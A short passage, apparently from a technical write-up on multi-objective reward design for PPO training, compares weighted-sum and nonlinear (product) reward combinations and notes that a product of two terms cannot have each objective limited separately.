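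Ambadkar and colleagues also warn that nonlinear combinations risk unstable training when objectives conflict, but they tested when to apply the weights in a sum. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence on PPO, and in their results the curved reward did better than the weighted sum. Limiting each objective separately does require a sum, however. A developer could treat UTA's u(h) and v(s) as two objectives and limit each one, but the product h × s has no separate terms to limit.
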